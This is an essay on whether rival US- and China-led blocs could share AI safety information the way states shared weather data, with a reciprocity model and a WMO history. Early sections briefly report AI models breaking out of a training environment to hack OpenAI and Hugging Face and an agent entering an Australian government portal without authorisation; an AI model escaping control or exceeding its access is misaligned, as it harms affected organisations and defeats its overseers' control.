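# Can rival blocs share AI safety information the way they share weather data?

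## What would be shared, between whom, and why rivals share anything

National weather services exchange observations every day, and they kept doing so throughout the Cold War. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations agency where states agree on weather observation and data exchange, coordinates this through its World Weather Watch programme. Whether rival governments could share AI safety information in the same way became a practical question in September 2026, when the United States and China agreed after a summit in Washington to set up a channel for AI incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). In the same week, the heads of two leading American AI companies went to the UN Security Council. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for fast, shared incident reporting, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked for a global alert system (Roytburg,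 *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026).

A channel for sharing AI safety information is of little use until the two sides agree on what to send and each has a reason to send information that might embarrass it or help its rival.

### The two blocs

Here, a bloc is a leading state together with the states and firms that coordinate their AI policy with it. The United States and China have each built an organisation of partners, and the membership lists are a rough guide to who belongs to each bloc.

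The American one is Pax Silica, a partnership to secure AI's supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Seven countries signed its declaration at its launch in December 2025: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), a timeline from a Washington think tank, counts 25 signatories by August 2026. India belongs to this camp too. In November it joined the United States and eight other countries in another declaration on protecting AI supply chains, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026).

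China's counterpart is the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Russia, Pakistan, Laos, Kazakhstan and Indonesia among them, and China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) adds Brazil, Venezuela, Ethiopia and Cameroon. A month later the organisation had 38 members, according to Stanciuc's *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026).

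The two blocs' memberships overlap. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, the American bloc, in June 2026 and became a founding member of WAICO three weeks later. Singapore, one of Pax Silica's seven original members, says it is considering joining WAICO, and Indonesia, already in WAICO, would like to belong to both. *As the US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn* (Chan and Tang, 2026) reports these cases, along with the State Department's position that a country cannot be a trusted Pax Silica partner while it takes a substantive part in a rival project. By August, according to Stanciuc, Washington was drafting a letter telling 35 countries this. Vietnam and Saudi Arabia had joined neither group by late August, according to Voronoi's *The AI Cold War* (2026), a short commentary with a map.

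Firms are even harder to assign to a bloc. The Saudi company Humain built its platform on a Chinese open model, while Saudi Arabia has a deal with Nvidia for advanced American chips. Mistral, the French developer, is trying to stay independent of both the United States and China.

For safety information, though, the long membership lists matter less than they seem to. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told Chan and Tang that perhaps only the United States and China can build the very largest models. Mistral is the nearest thing to an exception, with a model that outperforms some advanced Chinese ones. So a few companies have most of what would be worth exchanging: OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on one side, Moonshot and its Chinese competitors on the other. Weather is different because every country has its own and therefore has something to trade.

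### Three kinds of safety information

An *incident report* is an account of an AI system causing harm or near-harm, or acting outside the limits set for it. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI models broke out of their training environment and hacked OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for open-source models. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026) lists this alongside similar cases in which Anthropic's models, Google's Gemini and the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi-K3 acted outside the intended scope of their tests, so both blocs have incidents to report.

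An *evaluation result* is the outcome of a test of a model's abilities or behaviour. For example, a result might be that a model solved 120 of 200 hacking exercises.

A *dangerous-capability finding* is evidence that a model can materially help someone cause serious harm, such as through a cyberattack or a biological weapon. A hypothetical example is testers finding that a model can guide people with no laboratory training past the step where amateurs trying to grow a certain pathogen usually fail.

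These categories overlap. A short incident report on the July break-out would state that it happened and whom it hurt, but a full one would also explain how the models got out and which flaws they exploited. That much detail would make it a dangerous-capability finding as well.

None of them is much like a temperature reading. A reading is a number in an agreed unit, from a known place and time, so a forecaster in a rival country can use it without further explanation. The result of 120 exercises out of 200 means little unless the reader also knows how hard the exercises were, what tools the model had and how many attempts the tester allowed. Readings also arrive on a schedule, so forecasters notice the same day if a weather station goes silent. A month without incident reports, however, may mean that nothing happened or that someone concealed an accident.

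AI safety information also reveals more about its sender than weather data does. One temperature from one airfield reveals almost nothing about the country that sent it, and it is useless for forecasting within days. A capability finding reveals how strong a model is, where its safeguards fail and how good its developer is at testing, and a method for getting round a safeguard stays useful until someone fixes the flaw. Armies do plan around the weather, so the difference is one of degree, but it is large. Ownership also differs, because government services usually take the weather readings while private companies hold most of the AI information. A government that wants to share that information must first get it from the companies.

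### Why a rival would share at all

Some of the benefit of one country's AI safety work reaches other countries. Economists call something a *public good* when one party's use leaves no less for anyone else and nobody can easily shut others out. Fewer AI accidents are a public good. If a Chinese lab studies an American break-out and avoids repeating it, everyone whose computers the next runaway model might have entered benefits, including Americans. But each party would usually rather let somebody else provide a public good.

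Unlike the safety they produce, the reports can be shared with one partner and withheld from another. This gives a government something to bargain with, but only while a report is unpublished. Anthropic published its own account of how its models had compromised three other organisations, so a lab in Beijing can read it without owing anything in return. Publishing may well do more good than any private trade, but it leaves blocs to bargain only with what the companies have not already made public.

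Worry about *relative gains* can outweigh the shared benefit. A state may turn down an exchange that would benefit it because its rival would benefit more. This worry features strongly in how both capitals talk about AI. Chan and Tang quote President Trump's slogan that "whoever wins AI, wins." When Amodei called for slower development in September 2026, Trump dismissed the fears behind such calls as a conspiracy to help China, while the Chinese leadership and Chinese-backed media treated Amodei's warnings as fearmongering to help America. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports both reactions. Safety measures themselves also draw suspicion. At the Security Council, Pakistan, a founding member of WAICO, warned that steps taken in the name of safety must not become a way to deny countries technology.

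Much of the information is also *dual-use*, meaning useful both for protection or civilian work and for attack or military advantage. Studying a break-in, for example, takes similar abilities to carrying one out. Clement Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, told the Security Council that during the July attack his team tried to defend the company with closed American models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests, so the team fought off the attack with an open model from China. Written findings are dual-use too, and the sender cannot control how the recipient uses them.

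*Reciprocity*, or sharing on the condition that the other side shares too, is the usual remedy where no court can enforce a promise. It requires that the parties expect to deal with each other again, and that each can tell when the other stops keeping its side of the bargain. A small model shows how these two requirements interact.

### A model of repeated sharing

Two sides exchange data in rounds. In each round, a side gains b from the other's data and loses c by giving its own, with b larger than c. A gain one round from now is worth d times the same gain today, where d lies between 0 and 1 and reflects both impatience and the chance that the exchange will collapse for some unrelated reason. A side that withholds its data keeps receiving the other's for k rounds, after which its partner finds out and stops sending for good.

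A side that shares for ever collects b − c in every round. With discounting, the total is

(b − c)(1 + d + d² + …) = (b − c) / (1 − d).

A side that withholds from the start collects the full b for k rounds and nothing afterwards:

b(1 + d + … + d^(k−1)) = b(1 − d^k) / (1 − d).

Sharing is at least as good as withholding when the first total is no smaller than the second. The factor 1 − d cancels, which leaves b − c ≥ b − b·d^k, and so

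d^k ≥ c/b.

The left-hand side is the weight a side gives today to the moment when its partner would catch it withholding information. The right-hand side is the loss from disclosure as a fraction of the benefit. Sharing lasts if that moment is near enough, or the side cares enough about the future, to outweigh the loss.

In an invented example, d is 0.9, b is 10 and c is 2, so c/b is 0.2. Permanent sharing is worth 80. Withholding is worth 79.4 if discovery takes 15 rounds and 81.5 if it takes 16, so sharing remains the better choice if the partner discovers withholding within about 15 rounds. If c rises to 8, c/b is 0.8 and permanent sharing is worth only 20. Withholding is then worth 19 if discovery takes two rounds and 27 if it takes three, so the partner has about two rounds to notice. The table gives the longest detection delay at which sharing is still the better choice, for these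 and other invented values.

| Cost as a share of benefit (c/b) | d = 0.8 | d = 0.9 | d = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 7 rounds | 15 rounds | 31 rounds |
| 0.5 | 3 rounds | 6 rounds | 13 rounds |
| 0.8 | 1 round | 2 rounds | 4 rounds |

The length of a round matters less than the calendar time before one side discovers that the other is cheating. If the two sides trade daily instead of yearly, each discounts very little from one round to the next, so d moves towards 1. Frequent exchange helps mainly because a gap in a daily series shows up quickly.

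Relative gains fit into the same arithmetic. Suppose each side counts a fraction r of whatever its rival gains as a loss of its own, and the same fraction of whatever its rival loses as a gain. Working through the two totals again gives

d^k ≥ (c + rb) / (b + rc).

With d at 0.9 and c/b at 0.2, setting r to 0.5 raises the right-hand side from 0.2 to about 0.64 and cuts the tolerable delay from 15 rounds to 4. At r = 1, where two governments care only about being ahead of each other, the right-hand side equals 1 and no delay is short enough. Such governments will not sustain an exchange, however little they give up by sharing data. Most governments presumably fall somewhere in between, and their slogans are not a reliable guide to r.

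Rivals are probably less likely to share AI safety information than weather data, because disclosing it does more harm to whoever discloses it, and a company can hide an accident inside its own network for a long time. But the model is crude and omits some important things.

It assumes that every round is like the last. A weather service sends similar data each day, but a testing team may make one finding worth more than years of routine reports. With b at 10, c at 2, d at 0.9 and discovery after two rounds, a side that hides one item risks losing future exchange worth about 65. If it would lose more than 65 by disclosing that item, it will hide it, even though it would have shared everything else. Reciprocity is therefore weakest for the findings a rival most wants.

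The model also treats each side as a single actor with one set of interests. In September 2026 Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. That same week, the US Treasury secretary was proposing an incident-notification mechanism to China. An official who favours sharing may lose the argument at home, and a company may keep an accident from its own government for fear of regulators or customers.

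The terms b and c include only what the two sides themselves gain and lose. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal without authorisation, as ChinaTechNews.com notes, and Australia would not be part of a channel between Washington and Beijing. When outsiders bear much of the harm, the two sides will tend to share less than would be best for the world as a whole. They might also share too much, for example by passing each other details of a software flaw while leaving everyone else who runs the software exposed.

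Even so, the model suggests three questions about any exchange between rivals. How much does each side gain from the other's data? How much would disclosure hurt it by revealing secrets, causing embarrassment or helping an opponent? How soon would the other side notice if it withheld data? The formula leaves out who runs the exchange, which can affect all three answers. A competent operator can set common units to make the data more useful, remove details that would be harmful to reveal, and notice when a report fails to arrive.

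## How the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged weather data

Countries had been exchanging weather data for more than seventy years when the Cold War began, but for most of that time the exchange had worked badly. It grew out of the telegraph, which from the 1850s let meteorologists collect readings from a wide area within hours and map the weather while it was still happening. European forecasters needed readings from beyond their own borders, and by the 1860s Paris was a hub for weather telegrams from across the continent. But the countries used different units and observed at different hours, so in 1873 the weather services of Europe and the United States founded the International Meteorological Organization (IMO) to agree on common standards. *Meteorology as Infrastructural Globalism* (Edwards, 2006) traces the later history of the exchange.

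The International Meteorological Organization (IMO) was more like a club of weather-service directors than a treaty body. Its standards were only recommendations, which any service could ignore. It had no permanent secretariat until 1926, and its yearly budget never exceeded $20,000. One of its main projects, the Réseau Mondial ("worldwide network"), aimed only to publish monthly and annual averages of pressure, temperature and precipitation from about 500 land stations. Most of the data came by post. The volume for 1911 appeared in 1917, and some later ones took up to thirteen years. During both world wars, almost all international exchange stopped.

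The directors disagreed for decades about whether to involve their governments. Some feared that official status would turn them from scientists into political representatives. Others thought that only governments could enforce the standards, and by the late 1930s most of the leadership agreed with them. In 1947 thirty-one governments signed the World Meteorological Convention in Washington. It came into force in 1950, and the IMO became the WMO the following year.

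Treaty status changed less than its supporters had hoped. Members promised to "do their utmost" to carry out WMO decisions, but any member could decline by giving the secretary-general its reasons. The Soviet Union kept observing every two hours, though most members thought every three hours was enough. In 1955 the WMO separated the rules it considered necessary for a minimum global data set from those it considered desirable, but for years members continued to depart often from even the necessary rules.

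On American legal advice, the treaty's drafters limited full membership to sovereign states that the United Nations recognised, which excluded divided Germany and the People's Republic of China. The WMO offered China observer status instead. China shared no weather data before 1956, while the Soviet Union shared most of its data.

### The Geophysical Year and Kennedy's proposal

The International Geophysical Year, a research campaign that ran from July 1957 to December 1958, was a large trial of scientific exchange between the superpowers. Scientists from 67 countries took part. The weather programme used about 2,100 surface stations and 650 stations that measured the upper air.

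The planners arranged for complete sets of the weather data to go to three centres, one in the United States, one in the Soviet Union and one at WMO headquarters in Geneva. Each host paid for its own centre. Because each superpower had a full copy, neither had to trust the other to look after the archive. But the process was slow, and the centres did not have the full set until 1961. They distributed it as 16,500 cards of miniature photographs, at about $6,000 a set. The same data on punch cards would have weighed around thirty tons.

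The Soviet Union shared readings from its weather stations but withheld much of its satellite data in the same campaign. It restricted what it would exchange about its space programme and released little beyond the kind of findings that scientists normally publish, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *History of U.S.-Soviet Cooperation in Space* (1985), a study for the US Congress. The study attributes this partly to secrecy and to the lack of a clear line between the Soviet military and civilian space programmes.

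Early in 1961, a science adviser to the new Kennedy administration asked Jule Charney, a pioneer of computer forecasting, for ideas about peaceful cooperation in space. Charney and the meteorologist Thomas Malone proposed a global study of the weather that the United States and the Soviet Union would start together. Heymann (2025) reconstructs the story in *Science diplomacy and politics* but warns that much of it rests on the two men's own recollections. Kennedy was supposed to propose the study to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, in Vienna that June, but the summit went badly. The Berlin Wall went up in August, and the Soviet Union resumed nuclear tests on 1 September. Kennedy still made the proposal to the UN General Assembly on 25 September.

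In December the General Assembly asked the WMO to study what could be done. The WMO gave the job to an American, Harry Wexler, and a Soviet meteorologist, Viktor Bugaev, who had a report ready by June 1962. It outlined the World Weather Watch, in which the world's weather services would share both raw readings and the work of turning them into forecasts. The WMO's congress approved the concept in April 1963. Rasmussen recounts in *International Cooperation in Meteorology* that members adopted the first full plan in 1967, after four years of planning. One of the plan's basic principles was that countries would use the system only for peaceful purposes.

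### The path of one observation

The plan joined three systems, one each for observing, telecommunications and data processing. Around 1970, a reading from a hypothetical station in Poland would have travelled through them roughly like this:

1. At noon Greenwich Mean Time, the observer reads the barometer, thermometer and other instruments. Observers in other countries do the same at that moment, whatever their local time, so that the readings together describe the atmosphere at a single instant. WMO standards govern how to build, use and calibrate the instruments.
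2. The observer converts the readings into groups of digits, which forecasters can use whatever language they speak. In a later version of the code, for example, the group 10123 means an air temperature of 12.3 °C. The first digit marks the group as a temperature, the second means "above zero", and the last three give the value in tenths of a degree.
3. The message goes to the national centre in Warsaw, which collects the country's reports and sends them to a regional hub.
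4. The hub passes them to the main trunk circuit, which connects the regions with three world centres, in Washington, Moscow and Melbourne.
5. Computers at the world centres use the scattered reports to estimate conditions at every point on a regular three-dimensional grid. They then calculate how those conditions will change.
6. The results travel back through regional centres, which add local detail, to the national centres. Forecasters in Warsaw use them to prepare Poland's forecasts.

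An American forecaster could therefore benefit from a reading taken inside the Warsaw Pact, and a Polish forecaster from calculations done near Washington. The WMO coordinated this, but its members owned the stations and computers. A small country could get a great deal in return for a few readings. According to *The Weather Machine* (Blum, 2019), joining in theory cost no more than a teletype machine. By 1975, a hundred weather services could also pick up pictures directly from passing satellites with a fairly cheap receiver.

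### The line between Moscow and Washington

The superpowers also built their own weather link, which went much less smoothly. In June 1962 Hugh Dryden, the deputy head of NASA, and Anatoly Blagonravov of the Soviet Academy of Sciences agreed to exchange data from their countries' weather satellites. The link would carry selected pictures of cloud cover, especially of storms and fronts, with their coordinates and maps summarising the clouds, as well as ordinary weather charts. AIP's *International Cooperation in Space Research* (1963) quotes these terms, which the two governments announced on 5 December 1962, weeks after the Cuban missile crisis. People called the link the "cold line" to distinguish it from the emergency "hot line" of 1963.

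Setting up the line for exchanging weather data involved classified cables, high-level diplomacy and arguments over whether the United States or the Soviet Union would gain more from the data, according to Harper (2010), in *"Cool line" for "hot line" times*. The American military also wanted to keep spying out of the talks. An Air Force memo, *Lt Col Trakowski's Conference with Dr. Dryden* (Worthman, 1963), describes an officer asking Dryden whether anyone had seriously proposed switching off the sensors of an American weather satellite over the Soviet Union. Dryden joked that he had suggested it himself, and the officer rebuked him. Observation from space, inspections of launch sites and advance notice of launches were not negotiable.

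In January 1964, NASA's head, James Webb, told President Johnson that the agency's terms were to exchange nothing where national security was at stake without "certain, comparable, and verifiable information" from the Soviet side. In *US-USSR Cooperation in Space Research Programs*, Webb (1964) also complained of Soviet delays. Dryden had written to Blagonravov in mid-August with a list of urgent tasks and heard nothing until December.

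The line fell well behind the timetable that negotiators had discussed in Rome in March 1963.

| Step | Planned date | Actual date |
|---|---|---|
| Test of the line | January 1964 | Protocol for the line agreed in June 1964 |
| Ordinary weather data | First half of 1964 | October 1964 |
| Satellite data from both sides | Second half of 1964 | August 1966 |

*The Partnership*, a NASA history (Ezell and Ezell, 1978), gives the October 1964 date. The line may have carried little ordinary traffic even after that, since the Office of Technology Assessment describes it as "long inactive" before the Soviets began supplying data in the later 1960s.

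The missing Soviet satellite pictures caused the most trouble. Pictures had to arrive within about six hours to help forecasters. In Rome the Soviet delegation had said that it had none to offer yet but expected usable ones by the middle of 1964. In May 1965 Blagonravov told Dryden privately that Soviet pictures were worse than American ones and did not meet the agreed specification. He said the Soviet weather service did not want to send poor pictures because they might raise questions about whether the exchange was equal. NASA's *Status of US-USSR bilateral negotiations* (1965) records the conversation and includes a guess that the Soviet Union had no weather satellite system yet. NASA planned to warn Blagonravov that if the pictures still did not come, the United States might have to suspend the exchange of ordinary weather data too.

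They came fifteen months later. In August 1966 Moscow announced that it would supply other countries with data from Cosmos 122, a satellite launched in June. The CIA told the president in *The Daily Brief* (1966) that none of the earlier Soviet weather satellites had worked properly. NASA's guess had been close to the truth, and the Soviet Union had been hiding a weakness more than protecting a secret. The New Zealand newspaper Press reported in *Weather Data* (1966) that the first transmission over the line surprised and cheered weather officials in Washington. But the Office of Technology Assessment notes that the data reached American scientists later, and were of poorer quality, than they had expected.

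The exchange improved during the 1970s. NASA's *U.S.-Soviet Agreement* (1971) reports that a further agreement that year covered ways to improve the existing weather exchanges. By 1977 the two countries were regularly exchanging satellite data, and a new series of Soviet satellites was producing pictures that showed details about 2 kilometres across, according to Whelan's *Soviet Attitude Toward International Cooperation in Space*, a study for the US Senate. The line used for the exchange closed in 1984.

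Callahan (2014), in *Weather Satellites and the Ethos of Global Collaboration in the Cold War*, calls the line the political basis for the World Weather Watch. The negotiations may well have helped, but the dates suggest that the line itself mattered less than that. The WMO approved the World Weather Watch more than a year before the line carried anything, and the worldwide system was still running after the line closed.

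The line is probably the closer precedent for AI, because it connected just two rivals, it dealt with a new technology of military importance, and each side kept count of what it gave and received. It also shows how hard it can be to interpret a delay, because Washington could not easily tell whether the Soviet Union had no working satellites or was refusing to share.

### What stayed secret

Both governments withheld a good deal of information while they exchanged weather data. The Soviet Union, for example, sent readings from stations near its northern borders without giving their exact locations, presumably for military reasons. The US Air Force's weather service worked out the probable locations anyway by comparing several months of readings with its own weather analyses to see where they fitted best.

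The United States also ran a military weather system, which from 1962 until 1994 included satellites nearly identical to the civilian ones. American military observers shared most of their basic readings, but their services kept some data and forecasts secret. There is little evidence that the secret forecasts were better than the public ones, and around 1960 the Air Force dropped some of its own in favour of civilian products. But Edwards points out that the military network would still give American forecasters data if war cut off the civilian exchange.

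The CIA, the National Security Agency and the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, also secretly collected foreign weather data, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Weather or Not*. Part of the work was judging whether an intercepted report was accurate or meant to deceive.

Attempts to change the weather were even more sensitive. By the late 1950s, Soviet scientists had a nearly operational method for clearing certain kinds of fog from airports, several years before the United States began a similar programme. In a since-declassified report, the CIA warned that such techniques could have immediate offensive and defensive military uses. Harper (2007) notes in *Weather diplomacy* that the American military secretly funded experiments in the 1960s to see whether weather control could produce a weapon. Kennedy had told the United Nations in 1961 that cooperation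 on forecasting would eventually extend to weather control, but both militaries remained interested in weather as a weapon well into the 1970s.

Most of these secrets concerned how each country gathered weather data or what it could do with them. Routine readings revealed little about either, so they were easier to share.

### Why the exchange lasted

An explanation of why the Cold War exchange lasted must also account for the cases where sharing failed or lagged. Exchange collapsed during both world wars, China sent nothing before 1956, and the Soviet Union began sharing satellite pictures years after it began sharing ordinary readings.

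The most obvious reason the two countries exchanged weather data is that forecasters need data from beyond their borders. This need grew during the Cold War. By the end of the 1950s, computer models were starting to cover a whole hemisphere, and gaps in the data caused more problems for them than for people drawing weather maps by hand. The Australian meteorologist Sue Barrell told Eos, in *Science Without Borders* (2023), that forecasts in the United States would get worse if New Zealand stopped sharing its data. Edwards told the magazine that weather forecasting returns 25 to 50 times what it costs.

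But European forecasters also needed foreign data in 1914 and 1939, and their governments still cut off the exchange. Mutual need explains why weather services wanted to share, but not why governments let them. The Cold War exchange probably survived in large part because the superpowers never fought each other directly. Hostility short of war did not stop it. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the American and Cuban weather services kept trading their routine reports.

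The two countries may also have shared weather readings partly because the readings soon go out of date. The Soviet choice of what to hide fits this explanation well, since the location of a station near the border stays useful for years. But a short useful life offers no protection in wartime, when a fresh reading can be exactly what an attacker wants. It cannot fully explain peacetime sharing either, because after the Geophysical Year both superpowers kept full archives of each other's weather data, which researchers could use for decades. Those data were safe to share because they revealed little of military importance, whether old or new.

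It also helps that other countries can easily notice when a station stops reporting. False readings risk detection too, because they may conflict with those from neighbouring stations. In the repeated-sharing model, this means a country can cheat only briefly before its partners find out.

In the model, though, the partner then stops sharing, and there is less sign of that in the history. Everyone could see that China was sending nothing, but this made no difference for years. NASA noticed the missing Soviet pictures straight away and was still waiting for them in 1966. In 1978 the Soviet Union withdrew a satellite it had promised for a year-long global weather experiment, presumably because of technical problems. The United States filled the gap with one of its own satellites, at an extra cost of $3.2 million, and the Soviet Union kept full access to the results. Whelan reports that the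 Soviet Union was still contributing about ten of the forty or so ships and one of the two main data centres. Excluding it would have made everyone's data worse, including America's. Weather exchange seems to have depended less on the threat of retaliation than sharing does in the model, because retaliating would also have hurt the country doing it and a partial contribution was still worth having.

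State ownership and common standards also made sharing easier. Governments ran the weather services and could tell them to send their data. But governments had largely had this control since the nineteenth century, and standards were still a mess at the end of the Second World War. The *Handbook of Meteorology* of 1945 did not attempt a worldwide survey of weather codes because there were far too many. Much of the standardisation came later, as a result of the exchange. By 1972 the WMO and the UN's development programmes had spent about $55 million on helping poorer countries, including 1,500 training fellowships. Trainees learned WMO methods, and donated instruments were built to WMO standards. The United States gave the most to the WMO's own aid fund, and the Soviet Union typically gave about half as much, nearly all of it in equipment and services.

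Even then, scientists in the 1970s found persistent differences between American and Soviet readings from weather rockets. In August 1977 a Soviet research ship anchored off the coast of Virginia, and the two countries launched rockets in 22 simultaneous pairs to compare their instruments in the same air.

State ownership did little to speed up the satellite exchange. The Soviet negotiators came from the Academy of Sciences, which seemed to Webb to be one step removed from the people who ran the space programme. In 1965 Blagonravov admitted that he had no authority to negotiate on any subject. A civilian service both held the ordinary weather readings and had permission to send them, which helped that exchange.

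Foreign policy also favoured the exchange. Johnson's government hoped that the World Weather Watch would draw non-aligned countries towards the United States. Long (2010) argues in *World Weather Watch and the Cold War* that the superpowers were competing to look like open and generous leaders in science. Edwards cites the historian Walter McDougall's finding that Kennedy's proposals for the peaceful use of space were covertly meant to head off legal objections to spy satellites. Countries that relied on weather satellites overhead would find it awkward to object to other kinds.

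These motives help explain why the World Weather Watch got so much money and attention in the 1960s. They explain less about the everyday exchange, which began before Kennedy took office and which weather services could carry on without high-level agreement. Politics seems to have mattered more for the bilateral line, which needed such agreement to get started.

Edwards also offers an explanation for why leaving became so hard. Under the IMO, countries cooperated only when it suited them. The World Weather Watch made this harder, because once a country had bought the equipment, trained the staff and come to rely on forecasts made from everyone's data, it could leave only by building its own network or accepting worse forecasts. Edwards calls this "infrastructural globalism" and describes the resulting cooperation as "quasi-obligatory". The WMO could not force anyone to take part, but for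 most countries a separate system was almost unthinkable.

The best evidence that countries share weather data because they feel bound to comes from governments that had a reason to stop sharing it freely. In the 1990s some European governments considered selling their data to recover costs. In 1995 the WMO defined a set of basic data that members had to share freely (it replaced this policy in 2021), and most of these governments complied. The argument is harder to test where sharing benefits everyone, because countries would keep sharing whether or not they felt bound to.

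The argument also applies better to small countries than to the superpowers. The United States and the Soviet Union each had satellites and a world centre, and the American military had its own weather network. Both could have managed alone better than any other country, though their forecasts would have been somewhat worse.

The World Weather Watch only began operating after 1967, so it cannot explain why the exchange survived the 1950s or the Cuban missile crisis. In those years, the exchange depended on forecasters needing the data and governments seeing little harm in sharing it. The shared system later made the exchange harder to stop. Rivals who are only starting to exchange AI safety information have no such system, so the first reports would have to be useful enough to keep them sharing until they built one.

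## When weather and river data were withheld

Governments that had exchanged weather reports for decades stopped doing so in both world wars because the data had military value. Ships, aircraft, artillery and poison gas all depend on wind and visibility. Most European weather arrives from the west, so German forecasters could use a fresh reading from western Britain to predict the next day's weather. The warring states suspended their public reports or sent them in cipher. Allies with the key could still use the ciphered data, so some exchange continued within each alliance.

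Countries that lost their neighbours' data tried to replace it. During the First World War neutral Norway stopped receiving British weather reports, and the physicist Vilhelm Bjerknes got the Norwegian government to support a dense network of Norwegian stations. In the Second World War Germany sent ships, aircraft and submarines into the Atlantic and the Arctic to take readings, and in 1943 one submarine's crew set up an automatic weather station on the coast of Labrador. British codebreakers used German weather messages to break into naval ciphers, because the Germans sent the same readings in more than one cipher.

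In the repeated-sharing model, a war between the two sides can make each side lose more by disclosing its data than it gains from the other's. War also makes future exchange much less valuable, since neither side can count on having a partner afterwards.

Mainland China's silence before 1956 probably had more to do with Beijing's unwillingness to share its weather readings than with its absence from the WMO. China had signed the WMO convention in 1947, but after the Communist victory in 1949 the government in Taiwan kept the seat until 1972. Beijing began sharing readings sixteen years before it took that seat. Weather services commonly broadcast their coded reports by radio, so a foreign forecaster with a receiver and a code book could use them without diplomatic relations with the sender. China had also fought American forces in Korea from 1950 to 1953, which gave it a wartime reason for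 secrecy.

### The commercial dispute and Resolution 40

The next threat to the exchange came from countries that were at peace and mostly allied. In the 1980s, while private forecasting companies were growing, several governments pressed their weather services to recover costs by charging for data. Neil Gordon, who represented New Zealand at the WMO, described one dispute to Eos. France sent observations to the United States for use in weather models, and the data then went to American companies such as AccuWeather, which sold services back into France. This created a risk that France would stop sending its data.

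According to *WMO Data Exchange* (Riishojgaard, Zillman and colleagues, 2021), the WMO's 1995 congress faced "a complete breakdown of international data exchange". Zillman was a senior WMO officer at the time, so this is partly a participant's account, but Gordon also recalled that the exchange almost shut down.

Forecasters still needed one another's data, and the countries involved were not enemies, but weather services had no control over how others used the data they shared. A service could now lose customers to a company using the service's own readings, and the foreign service that had received those readings had no clear duty to prevent it.

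The congress settled the dispute with Resolution 40, which it adopted unanimously. Under the resolution, WMO members "shall" provide "essential" data free and without restrictions. They "should" also provide "additional" data, but they may limit its re-export for commercial purposes. The essential data, as WMO listed them in an annex, include:

- reports every six hours from basic regional networks of land stations
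- all available readings from ships, buoys, aircraft and weather balloons
- severe-weather warnings
- whatever satellite data the satellite operators agree to include

The aim was to describe the atmosphere at a scale of about 200 kilometres and six to twelve hours. That scale is useful for global forecasts but probably too coarse for much of the local forecasting that companies sell.

Companies could have got round limits on raw data by using products made from it, so WMO members agreed on a test for which products the limits would cover. Products of global models were exempt, whatever data had gone into them. Other products were covered if they would be much worse without the restricted data and if someone could easily extract that data or clearly identify its use. A similar test might suit AI evaluations, since only some summaries would let a reader reconstruct a dangerous method.

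A weather service could also cut off its additional data to a country that ignored its conditions. The resolution gave it no such right over the essential data, so this retaliation did not threaten the readings that everyone's forecasts needed most.

Sue Barrell, who led the WMO's later review of the policy, told Eos that the resolution's weakness was that it never specified which data members had to share. That is a little harsh, given the annex, but wording such as "as many data as possible" did let each government decide much of what to share.

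### What WMO members must share now

In October 2021 the congress replaced Resolution 40 and separate resolutions on water and climate data with a single Unified Data Policy, which kept the two tiers under different names.

| | Resolution 40 (1995) | Unified Data Policy (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects | Weather and related data | Weather, climate, water, atmospheric composition, snow and ice, oceans, space weather |
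| Members "shall" share | Essential data | Core data |
| Members "should" share | Additional data | Recommended data |
| Possible conditions on the second tier | Limits on commercial re-export | Licences, fees or other conditions |
| Place of the detailed list | Annex to the resolution | Mostly technical regulations, which the congress can change more easily |

The policy does not by itself oblige a country to send any particular reading. The specific obligations are in WMO's technical regulations, as WMO (2021) explained before the vote. For land stations, the main one concerns the Global Basic Observing Network. Riishojgaard and colleagues describe plans to set numerical targets for what members measure, how often and how densely, and to make international exchange of the data compulsory.

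Even with these obligations, WMO (2021) affirmed in the approved policy that governments that have "done their utmost" may choose how, and how far, they make data available. In the same clause, WMO warned that international exchange cannot last without reciprocity.

Under WMO's *Basic Documents* (2013), members can opt out of a technical requirement by giving their reasons, as they could in the 1950s. Disputes about the convention that members cannot settle through negotiation or the congress go to an arbitrator, whom the president of the International Court of Justice normally appoints. With two-thirds of the votes cast, the congress can suspend the rights and privileges of a member that fails in its obligations. The convention does not provide for fines or inspections. In practice, a member has to try to share the core data and has to explain itself if it does not.

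Compliance varied widely just before the new policy. The WMO published a map of the surface-pressure readings that reached global forecasting centres at noon Greenwich time on 27 April 2021, and called members' implementation "highly inconsistent". Some of the gaps were due more to poverty than to secrecy. Riishojgaard and colleagues note that coverage had shrunk over the previous twenty years in many parts of the world, especially developing countries. Threats could not produce the missing observations. The WMO's remedy includes a fund to help pay for them.

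Private companies can also restrict data. The 2021 policy covers core data that governments acquire from others as well as data from their own instruments, but the WMO cannot make a company sell data on the policy's terms. Spire, an American satellite company, had contracts worth $23.6 million in 2022 to supply data to NOAA, the US agency for weather and oceans. NOAA could pass the data to researchers but not to Spire's competitors. AI companies could set similar limits on their safety information unless their governments forced them to disclose it.

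### Exchange with Russia after February 2022

Russia's invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022 tested the distinction between essential data and the rest. Petteri Taalas, then head of the WMO, told Eos that Russia had stopped delivering data from its weather radars two weeks before the invasion. Forecasters use radar data to monitor rainfall over short periods.

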